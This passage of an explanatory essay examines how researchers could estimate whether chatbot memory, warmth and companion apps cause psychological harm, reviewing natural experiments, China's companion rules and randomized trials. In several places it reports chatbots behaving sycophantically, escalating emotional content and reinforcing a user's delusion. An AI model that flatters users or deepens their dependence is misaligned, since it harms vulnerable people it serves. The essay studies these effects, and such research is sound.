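Exclusion requires the launch to affect harm only by getting people to use memory. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, treats this as separate from independence, and the distinction is important because a coin flip guarantees only independence. Suppose the company also installed a new model in the East with the memory feature, and the model raised everyone's risk there by 0.05 points, whether or not they used memory. Only half of the regional difference is then due to memory:

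(0.10 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.10 percentage points

The original estimate of 0.20 was double the true effect. Companies often ship several changes together, so this error could easily happen. Exclusion can also fail when no new model ships with memory. People who would use memory in either region might get it in January in the East but not discover the address trick until April in the West. The launch would then give the easterners three more months of memory, and any harm from those months would enter the estimate, even though the researcher counts these people as users in both places.

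The remaining condition, monotonicity, requires that nobody would use memory only if the app withheld it. Suppose 5% of users are contrarians who would do this, and memory raises their risk by 2 points. Another 55% use memory only if the app offers it, and it raises their risk by 0.20 points, as before. The launch still raises use by 50 points overall, but the estimate is (0.55 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 2) / 0.50 = 0.02 points, which is close to zero even though memory harms both groups. Few people would be contrarian about a feature launch, but a ban is more likely to violate monotonicity because news coverage may send curious people to the banned product.

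Even if all four conditions hold, the study has to be very large because harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.50% and 1.60%, the researcher would need about 240,000 people in each region. A chatbot company has that many users, but few outside researchers could recruit that many people.

### Outages and other existing instruments

Outside randomized experiments, no published study appears to have used an instrumental variable to estimate psychological harm from chatbots. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that relatively little research estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health by any method.

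The nearest example is about learning. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) studied 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's homework resembled code that ChatGPT wrote for the same question. They used ChatGPT's outages as the instrument, because a student working during an outage had less chance to copy, for reasons unrelated to ability.

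An ordinary regression suggested that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's later grades by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using outages as the instrument raised the estimate to 0.06. But the outages predicted past copying only weakly, with an F-statistic (a measure of an instrument's strength) of 5.60. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Weak instruments can make an estimate and its margin of error unreliable. Two laboratory experiments in the same paper found no significant overall effect of chatbot access on learning, though some students in them used the chatbot for explanations as well as answers.

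Outages would be harder to use for studying mental health. Most last minutes or hours, which may be long enough to change a homework answer but not to stop a delusion from developing. Heavy users are also more likely to encounter one. Lehmann and colleagues had a similar problem, because slower students encountered more outages, and they adjusted for the time each student took. But Owen's hours of use are part of what needs explaining. A better design would compare everyone in an affected area with everyone in an unaffected one, whether or not they tried to log in. Also, if losing the app at two in the morning frightens someone, the outage has affected him directly, which violates the exclusion restriction.

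An instrument can also come from people's habits before chatbots existed. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicts which households would take up ChatGPT from how much of their 2021 browsing was on sites that ChatGPT could easily replace. The paper's outcomes are browsing times. Using the same instrument to study loneliness would be risky, because a household that spent its evenings in 2021 reading advice forums may have been lonelier to begin with.

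### Staggered memory launches

OpenAI's June 2026 memory system, which reached paying subscribers in the United States first, resembles the invented example. Access varied by country and by subscription. Subscription is a poor instrument, since people choose to pay, often because they use the product a lot. Country is a better one. A researcher could compare American subscribers with, say, Canadian ones before and after the launch if she could link their accounts to a measure of health.

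Independence is plausible here if the two groups were following similar trends. Exclusion is the main worry, because a company that ships a new memory system may adjust the model or the system prompt in the same week. Outsiders often can't check this, but a complete log of changes, by date and country, would let a researcher discard launches that coincided with other changes. The launch also has to change what people's chatbots remember. For subscribers who already had an older memory system, the estimate would measure the effect of the upgrade, not the effect of having memory at all.

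Companies sometimes also reduce what users can retrieve. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of changes that companies made to AI companions, reports that the companion app Chai experimentally limited visible chat history to the last 14 days. Whether or not the model's own memory changed, users lost old chats that they valued as records and as places to resume a story, so the limit doesn't isolate the effect of the model's memory.

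### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, and some users became strongly attached to it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, describes how OpenAI then changed access to it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o, then restored it after users protested. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

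The swap is useful for causal inference because users didn't choose its date. It also compares two trained models within one product, which is the comparison needed to support a claim about "the model". Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested how such models differ in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They sent scripted messages from invented users in distress to GPT-4o and two later models, and had a model score the 2,100 replies out of 10. On average, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding harmful advice (9.28 against 9.70), and empathy scarcely changed. So even a perfect study of the swap would estimate the combined effect of safer and less safe behaviour. The scores also don't measure how the replies would affect real users.

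The August removal is a weak instrument because it lasted only days. It also applied to most users at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. By February, anyone still using GPT-4o had deliberately chosen it over the default, so comparing these people with other ChatGPT users would reintroduce self-selection. The September change creates a further problem with relevance, because people who brought their distress to GPT-4o were already getting some replies from other models. Retiring it may therefore have had the least effect on these conversations, which are the most important ones to study.

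Most studies of the removal measured what people wrote about it. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito calls the event a natural experiment but stopped at 48 hours because OpenAI was making undocumented changes to GPT-5, so later posts might have been reactions to a different model. In Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, about 27% of 1,482 posts under the hashtag #keep4o expressed a personal attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai claims only associations. Wu classified 61,846 posts by theme, reasons for keeping the model and demands. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked daily sentiment and topics around the GPT-5 launch in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners.

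None of these studies estimates whether GPT-4o harmed its users, and their samples wouldn't allow it. Someone who slept better after losing GPT-4o had little reason to post under #keep4o, and someone too ill to post would also be missing.

GPT-4o's launch might be more useful than its removal, because people can't grieve for a model they haven't used. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts and found that those about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, became steadily more common almost immediately after the launch in May 2024. The model may have drawn people into emotional use, but people may also have become more willing to write about such use, and Dai and colleagues don't make a formal causal claim. The increase in posts about mental health support also doesn't show that illness increased.

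### China's companion rules

China's rules on chatbots that simulate a person and sustain an emotional relationship took effect on 15 July 2026. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that they forbid providers to induce emotional dependence in users of any age or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Doubao and Qwen stopped offering custom characters around that date, after roughly ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though many never used a companion.

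Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Qwen's companion feature closed at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted them. This difference looks useful because a researcher could compare the two groups in August, when Doubao's users still had an official way to keep their characters and Qwen's did not.

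Whether this changed companion use enough is uncertain. One Doubao user told Sixth Tone that she tried Maoxiang but quickly gave up because of the adverts and because her characters kept breaking role. Qwen's users could move to smaller apps, which Just Security reports kept running. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) describes people uploading their chat histories to other apps to revive their partners. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found signs that Italians were using tools that hide a user's location to get round Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. A study that assumed everyone had stopped would divide by too large a drop in use and understate the effect. The estimate would also leave out the people who found a way round, who are probably the most attached.

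Independence is doubtful because people chose between Doubao and Qwen for their own reasons. A comparison with users in another country would have a different problem, because the rules also require a break reminder after two hours of continuous use, warnings about dependence, and intervention when a provider detects a user in crisis. If harm fell in China, the warnings on the surviving apps might explain part of the drop. It is also unclear when the rules began to affect users. The government published them in April, and one user told Sixth Tone that she was already "very worried and scared" in May.

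The press accounts establish that some users were distressed, but because they rely on interviews with people who were willing to talk, they can't show how common the distress was or whether the companions had been doing harm.

An age limit may offer a cleaner comparison than a national rule. Do and colleagues recount that Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in late 2025. Someone aged 17 and a half is much like someone aged 18 and a half, but only the younger one lost access. Comparing users just below and just above the limit would help with independence, although the younger group would regain access within months, and teenagers can lie about their age. It wouldn't solve the problem that losing a companion can itself affect the user.

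### When the removal itself causes distress

A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao companion on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said it became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. When Doubao shut the feature down, she grieved, and she paid to build a replacement on another platform. Her account suggests that a companion can harm someone who then also suffers from losing it. For people like her, the exclusion restriction fails because the shutdown affects their health directly as well as by ending their use.

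Do and colleagues tried to measure this kind of distress. They listed 30 disruptions, including GPT-4o's removal and the age limit at Character.AI, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used text classifiers to count how many sounded anxious, stressed or suicidal, and posts from three unrelated forums to help account for wider trends. On average, the odds of anxious expression rose by 10.1% after a disruption and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for suicidal expression ran from about −1% to +25%. Suicidal expression rose more after events that took away something people relied on to sustain the relationship than after events that didn't.

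These estimates may be too high. Unless users had lost access entirely, an event was listed only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction. Upset people may also post more after a disruption, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mood changed. But the general finding agrees with the interviews and earlier research. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) studied Replika's earlier removal of a feature, using controlled experiments and posts from before and after the change. Do and colleagues cite research on Replika's removal of erotic role-play that found mourning and worse mental health among users who could still talk to their companions.

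The distress of losing a companion can be large enough to reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using a companion raises a person's score on a distress scale by 2 points, and that losing it raises the score by 3 points in the first month. During the first month after a ban, people who stopped using the companion would score 1 point higher than before (−2 + 3). A researcher who used the ban as an instrument would report that the companion lowered their distress by 1 point, when it actually raised it by 2.

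Waiting helps if the grief fades. If only half a point of it remains after six months, the people who stopped are 1.5 points better off, and the estimate has the right sign but is still too small. Do and colleagues found that the odds of stressed expression rose by 5.8% at first and then declined by about 0.4% a day, which would erase the rise in about two weeks. They found no comparable decline for anxious or suicidal expression after an average event, and their data stop at 14 days. Waiting also gives people time to find another companion, which weakens the instrument. And it doesn't help with permanent outcomes. If the shock of a shutdown leads to a suicide in the first week, that death is still in the data a year later.

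Another reply is to study only new users, who have no earlier model to lose. A researcher could compare people who joined ChatGPT in February 2025 and used GPT-4o until early August with people who joined in late August and started on GPT-5. She couldn't use people who joined in July, because they went through the swap within weeks. This removes the grief, but the groups joined at different times of year and after different news coverage, so they may not be the same kind of people. OpenAI also released a notably flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, then rolled it back. After a complete ban nobody new can join, so the researcher would have to follow everyone who might have signed up, most of whom never would have. More importantly, the estimate would apply to the early months of use, whereas Chen's trouble grew as she became more attached.

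Leaving out the most attached users has a similar drawback. People who use a chatbot for practical tasks may not mourn it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users, mostly of this kind, to two weeks without AI assistants, and their loneliness fell. A removal could therefore be a reasonable instrument for such users, but it would reveal little about Owen.

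Launches don't cause the grief that removals do, so a staggered launch of a memory feature is a better instrument than any removal, provided that nothing else changed with it. Removals are still informative for a regulator who is considering a ban, because she needs to know the total effect of taking companions away from people who already have them, including the grief. She can compare people subject to a ban with similar people who aren't, without dividing by the change in use. This comparison requires independence but not exclusion. If the ban makes people worse off for a year, that is a reason to phase it in or not to impose it, even if the companions had been harming them.

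## Randomized trials: assigning a chatbot or taking it away

A ban or a staggered launch can at best approximate random assignment. In a randomized trial, researchers do assign people at random to use a chatbot or go without it, but participants have already chosen to take part, and they still decide what to type and often how long to talk.

### Assigned voices and chosen minutes

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all, which made nine groups. For four weeks, everyone had to chat for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit.

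People who used the chatbot for longer finished the four weeks lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to use it, so this comparison was not randomized. Their average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with one obvious confounder but not with anything that happened during the month. A woman whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week will probably chat for longer and finish lonelier, whichever voice she was assigned. The association was also small. An extra standard deviation of daily use went with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

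The trial did assign voice and text at random, so comparing them should be safer. At equal daily use, people with either voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with text. But holding use equal undoes some of the randomization, because the voices changed how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who uses text for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most of her group, while someone who uses the engaging voice for six minutes is typical. If keen users tend to be lonelier, matching people on minutes would make voice look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of minutes, would avoid this.

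The assigned voice raised minutes of use, but it would not be a valid instrument for them. It also changed what the chatbot wrote, which violates the exclusion requirement. An automated classifier rated 47% of the chatbot's messages as empathetic in the text version and 29% in the neutral voice.

Dropout weakens even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The exclusion rules removed people who skipped three days in a row or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Random assignment balanced the groups at the start, but if the flat voice and the lively voice put off different kinds of people, the remaining groups may no longer match. Because everyone had a chatbot, the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could be seasonal, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

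### Controlling the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how warm the chatbot was rather than how long people used it. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it generates a reply to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Theirs pushed a Llama model towards relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own and showing a friend's interest in the user. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

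Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults and assigned the versions at random. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, picking each day's topic from a menu and writing their own messages.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Both effects were largest for the moderately warm version. But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). People assigned to discuss personal matters finished with emotional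 health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to discuss policy.

An interval that narrow rules out a sizeable average effect on people like these, but a few of them could still have been seriously harmed. If a warm chatbot made one person in 200 worse by two standard deviations and did nothing to the others, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations.

When Kirk and colleagues separately tested the model steered for warmth, its sycophancy score also rose, from 37% at a warmth setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial therefore estimates the combined effect of warmth and any accompanying sycophancy.

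Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 other people who had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time. People were twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single session. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, but Kirk and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal because they recruited the two samples separately and didn't randomize people between them.

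### Replika against word games

Unlike these two trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned some people to go without a chatbot. The 183 participants were assigned either to chat with Replika about whatever they wanted or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), but the difference was gone by day 21.

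With 155 people finishing, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. That would be a large effect for ten minutes a day, so the null result is compatible with either modest harm or modest benefit.

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether Replika affected vulnerable people more. They used loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to sort the Replika group into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others. The vulnerable people did not report larger effects on their social lives. That is some reassurance, but participants were asked how helpful or harmful Replika had been for their relationships, which is hard to answer because they had to guess what those relationships would have been like without it. Owen, for example, might have said in April that the app was the most helpful thing in his life. The groups were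 also small.

### No memory, memory, or a ready-made profile

Two trials have randomized whether the chatbot had memory. Participants in Kirk's trial clearly noticed the difference. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their conversations, those whose chatbot had memory averaged 84 out of 100, and the others averaged 33. After four weeks, memory had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. It did lead people to see the AI as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points out of 100, and as more conscious, by 4.5 points.

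Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, made memory their main question. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. They then had a 15-to-20-minute conversation with a chatbot on each of five consecutive days, asking for advice about relationships. Chance put each person in one of three groups:

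- The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory group's chatbot received a summary of all the earlier conversations, which a model updated every night.
- The profile group's chatbot received a description of the user from the first day, which a model had written from the survey.

This is a trial of a policy in Fresh and Shin's sense, so the policy's effect includes any feedback loop that the memory rule set off. Users still chose what to disclose, but each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation, and the chatbot had instructions to keep to it.

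Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis covers 992 people. The table shows how far each personalized group differed from the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Memory | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies | +0.67* | +0.79* |
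| Closeness to the chatbot, average over five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the AI | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Self-reported disclosure, overall | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about what they had shared or decided | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Belief in their own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Uptake of the chatbot's advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
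| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |

People could tell that the chatbot was adapting to them, but this made little difference to how they felt about it. Akbulut and colleagues preregistered five questions, about closeness, over-reliance, self-disclosure, comfort with seeking advice, and regret. After correction for multiple tests, the memory group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of them. Where memory did have an effect, it sometimes made people more wary. Participants came to find it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, but the change was smaller among those whose chatbot remembered them.

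The first-day result for advice is odd because the memory group's chatbot had no memories stored yet. It did already have instructions for personalizing its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may account for the difference. Jain's tests on models had the same complication. A trial could isolate the effect of memory by giving the control group's chatbot the same instructions and an empty memory file.

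Participants in all groups said their conversations became more intimate over the week, and memory made no difference to these reports. In the chat logs, however, the number of personal disclosures grew by 0.16 per session without memory and by 0.25 with it. If that held up over months, memory would strengthen the feedback loop by giving the software more to store and later mention. But the growth rates are modest, the average difference between the groups fell just short of significance, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these exploratory results for the number of tests they ran.

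At the end of the week, the profile group was more comfortable than the control group with asking human experts for advice, by 0.29 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation that the trial didn't test: a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so competes with people.

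Akbulut and colleagues attributed much of the change they saw to repeated exposure. Closeness to the chatbot, for example, rose by about 0.15 points a session in every group. The randomization doesn't help test this explanation, because everyone was scheduled for five sessions and nobody went without a chatbot. The rise could partly come from the topics, which changed from day to day, or from answering the same questions five times.

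These null results may not apply to Owen. The trial had a good chance of detecting differences of 0.30 standard deviations but could have missed smaller ones. Its five conversations totalled 75 to 100 minutes, and by April Owen was spending three times that on the app in a day. The trial's chatbot was instructed to use what people had stated and not to speculate further about them, whereas Owen's app turned "may be" into a fact. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers also noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and they rightly rewrote its instructions for all groups to protect participants. The trial therefore estimates the effect of memory in a chatbot from which the researchers had already removed one of the more worrying behaviours.

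The reported results also don't include loneliness, depression or any other measure of mental health. Kirk's memory comparison is better evidence on those outcomes, with about 1,000 people in each group and four weeks of use. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that memory has a large average effect on ordinary volunteers within a month. Tests on models had found that memory can make replies far more sycophantic. Both findings can be true, because sycophancy does the most damage when a user says something that should be challenged, and someone asked to reflect on how she shows appreciation may not say anything like that.

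### Changing the memory from session to session

With fewer people, a researcher can change the chatbot's memory between sessions and compare each person's sessions with one another. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) did this with 40 people who kept a diary for four months by talking to a chatbot called Luke. The researchers randomly assigned one of seven memory systems to each of 1,872 sessions. The simplest gave Luke a summary of earlier conversations, and the others added varying amounts of the original text. Users wrote about whatever they liked and rated each session from 1 to 7.

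On standard tests of recall, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full record, but users' satisfaction barely changed. Among the 29 users analyzed, every system's average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only system's. Sumida and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's own average, so the result isn't distorted by some people rating more generously than others. But even the system with the least memory had a summary, so the study compared different amounts of memory and didn't test a chatbot with none.

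They also looked at 48 sessions in which a user had referred to something from an earlier chat. Satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. The study randomized the memory system but not whether Luke used it, so this finding is observational, like Fang's finding on minutes. A user in a good mood may report more satisfaction and also write fuller messages, which are easier to connect with earlier chats.

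The main weakness of rotation is carryover, where the treatment in one session affects later sessions. In this study, carryover can happen through the software, which rewrites the summary after each session and passes it to the next, whichever memory system that session uses. If full memory on Monday leads a user to confess something, Luke will have that information on Tuesday. The user can also carry over effects, such as a worry caused by Monday's conversation.

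Suppose a session with memory raises a person's distress by 1 point that day and by 2 points the next, as the person absorbs the conversation. These numbers are invented. Three researchers study this effect with one session a day, each using a different schedule. The table shows average distress above the person's normal level once the schedule is under way.

| Schedule | Memory on | Memory off | Difference |
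|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip every day | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Half the people always on, half always off | 3 | 0 | +3 |

With daily coin flips, half of all days follow a day with memory, whether or not memory is on that day. The delayed harm therefore adds 1 point to both columns and cancels out, so the researcher measures the same-day effect correctly but misses the delayed harm. Under strict alternation, the delayed harm always falls on a day when memory is off, so memory appears to calm people down. Only the third schedule gives the effect of living with memory.

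Sumida and colleagues rotated the systems at random, which is close to the first schedule. That is a reasonable way to study satisfaction with a chat, which probably fades by the next day, but a poor way to study dependence or delusion. Medical researchers who give patients two drugs in turn often leave a gap, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. A gap of a few days would not have returned Owen to what he believed in January. To study harms that build up, a trial needs to keep each person on the same memory system throughout, as the trials by Akbulut and Kirk did.

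### Two weeks without AI

The trials described so far assigned people a chatbot and a routine for using it. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, interrupted people's existing habits. They recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants decided what to do instead.

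Over the two weeks, loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, enough to move someone from the median loneliness score to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more social support and met people in person more often. Their emotional state and general psychological well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This may be partly because the two-week group still reported using AI less, although the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

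In the two-week group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the second $5.71. A rough calculation suggests that dropout is unlikely to explain the result. If the people who left differed from those who stayed in the same way in both groups, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.86 standard deviations more than the others' to produce a difference of 0.10 when giving up AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data for dropout and got similar estimates. It is harder to rule out that people felt better because they expected to, since everyone knew how long they were giving up AI for.

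### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

One might conclude that if giving up ChatGPT makes people less lonely, taking it up must have made them lonelier. In the notation for potential outcomes, the two effects are

starting: Y(use) − Y(never used)

stopping: Y(used, then stopped) − Y(use)

The effect of taking a chatbot away is equal and opposite to the effect of assigning one only if people who have stopped using it are in the same condition as people who never started.

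Deleting the app in June wouldn't have helped Owen. He would have gone on believing that his neighbours recorded his calls, much as a smoker who quits keeps the damage to his lungs. A trial of stopping among people like him might find no benefit at all, but that wouldn't show that the app had been harmless. Grief over losing a companion chatbot also makes stopping look less beneficial.

For Zhao's participants, the error could go the other way, because stopping ChatGPT use could reduce loneliness even if starting it had never increased it. In written answers at the end, some of the two-week group described asking family, friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Interrupting a habit can produce a burst of contact, and a two-week experiment can itself give people something to talk about. Someone who had never taken up ChatGPT might have typed the same questions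 into a search engine without asking anyone.

During two weeks without AI, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall didn't depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. This would be a sign that harm accumulates, but the trial didn't randomize account age. People who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as working from home, that make a break from AI more sociable for them.

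### Who gives up AI for $40 a week?

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for a trial that required participants to be willing to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, and 1,250 met all the criteria. This requirement excludes people who value AI at more than $40 a week, including those who need it for their jobs and those in love with a character, but keeps people who already wanted to cut down.

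The first kind of selection removes the people who would find stopping most painful, and perhaps also those who would benefit most from it. The second adds people who may find stopping unusually pleasant. Researchers can't determine the net result from the trial, because the people who refused aren't in it. A researcher could learn something by offering some people $40 and others, picked at random, $200. Owen, who talked only to his chatbot, would have turned down $40 to go without it for a week. People who would accept only the larger sum are presumably more attached, and the researcher could estimate whether stopping affects them differently.

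### When people choose the chatbot that flatters them

Outside a trial, people choose their own chatbots, and they may prefer a version that is bad for them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say they picked it because it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

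In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot with one of the same three styles or to no chatbot for three weeks. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day, choosing from 16 topics. Those with the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. None of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, so the difference in satisfaction didn't depend on memory.

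The difference of 0.19 points is an average over people who would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot and people who wouldn't. Suppose that tastes were the same in both experiments. If the whole effect fell on the 54.6% who prefer sycophancy, they lost about 0.35 points on average (0.19 / 0.546), and in a free market the people harmed by the product would be the ones who chose it. If the whole effect fell on everyone else, free choice would prevent the harm. The trial's average would be 0.19 either way, and because the two experiments used different people, their results can't show which case is closer to the truth. Researchers could find out by asking people for their preference first and then assigning a style at random regardless of the answer.

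### The people who don't volunteer

People also choose whether to join a trial, and few who do resemble Owen. In Fang's trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. In Zhao's, 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. In a survey a month after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 62% of the word-game players who responded said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting. This is good evidence that Replika isn't habit-forming for the average recruit, but clinicians worry about the people who downloaded it without being paid.

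Even a large sample from the general population contains few people who already use AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Kirk's participants matched the UK census on age, gender and race, and 4% of them were such users before the trial. That is about 80 people, or 16 for each of the five levels of warmth, which is far too few to estimate an effect on them separately.

Researchers sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. In the worked example with steady and vulnerable users, memory added 1 percentage point of risk for vulnerable people and nothing for the others. If 5% of a trial's volunteers were vulnerable, the average effect in the trial would be 0.05 points. Reweighting the results to match the companion app, where 40% of users were vulnerable, would give the correct figure of 0.4 points. This works only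 if the researchers have measured vulnerability and recruited enough vulnerable people, and if those people respond as the app's vulnerable users do. The last assumption is doubtful, because a lonely man who has never looked for an AI companion may differ from an equally lonely man who read reviews to find one. Unless researchers randomize the app's own new users, as some have proposed, they have to guess how much that difference matters.

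Volunteers also tell the chatbot different things. Owen's loop began when he mentioned his neighbours, but a paid participant with a set topic and a 20-minute session has little reason to bring up a private suspicion. Researchers also have a duty to keep participants safe. Kirk and colleagues monitored people's welfare and gave them a button to end any session and report harm. These precautions make a conversation like Owen's less likely in a trial.

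The trials are also too small and too short to detect a change in the rate of breakdowns. If 1% of adults developed a delusion in any six months, about three of the roughly 330 people in each of Akbulut's groups would do so in that time. Over the trial's five days, the expected number is 0.09, so even if memory had tripled the risk, the most likely number of cases in the memory group would still have been zero.

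## Randomizing new users at sign-up: how the design would work

A companion app could avoid the problem of unrepresentative volunteers by randomizing people who have already chosen to use it. If a user named Owen opened an account in January, the company's software would randomly assign him to one of three groups before he typed anything. The first group would have the app's memory on from the first conversation, and the second would have it off for six months. The third, the delayed group, would have it off for three months and then on.

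All three groups get the same model and system prompt, and any update goes to everyone at once. Researchers count hospital admissions and other serious harms in each group over the six months. They also have to decide whether the delayed group's memory will start empty in April or with a summary of the previous three months of chats. Users might react very differently to a chatbot that suddenly draws on those chats.

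This is randomized onboarding. Its main advantage is that people like Owen end up in every group, so a comparison between the groups is free of self-selection. The company could also randomize which trained model each user gets and keep the memory software the same.

The closest precedent is an experiment at Agnes AI, a Singapore chatbot company, described in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The company randomly gave 9,586 newly registered users either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Only the system prompt differed. Users with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. Their later sessions for socializing rose by 49.4%, and those for carrying out tasks rose by 12.2%.

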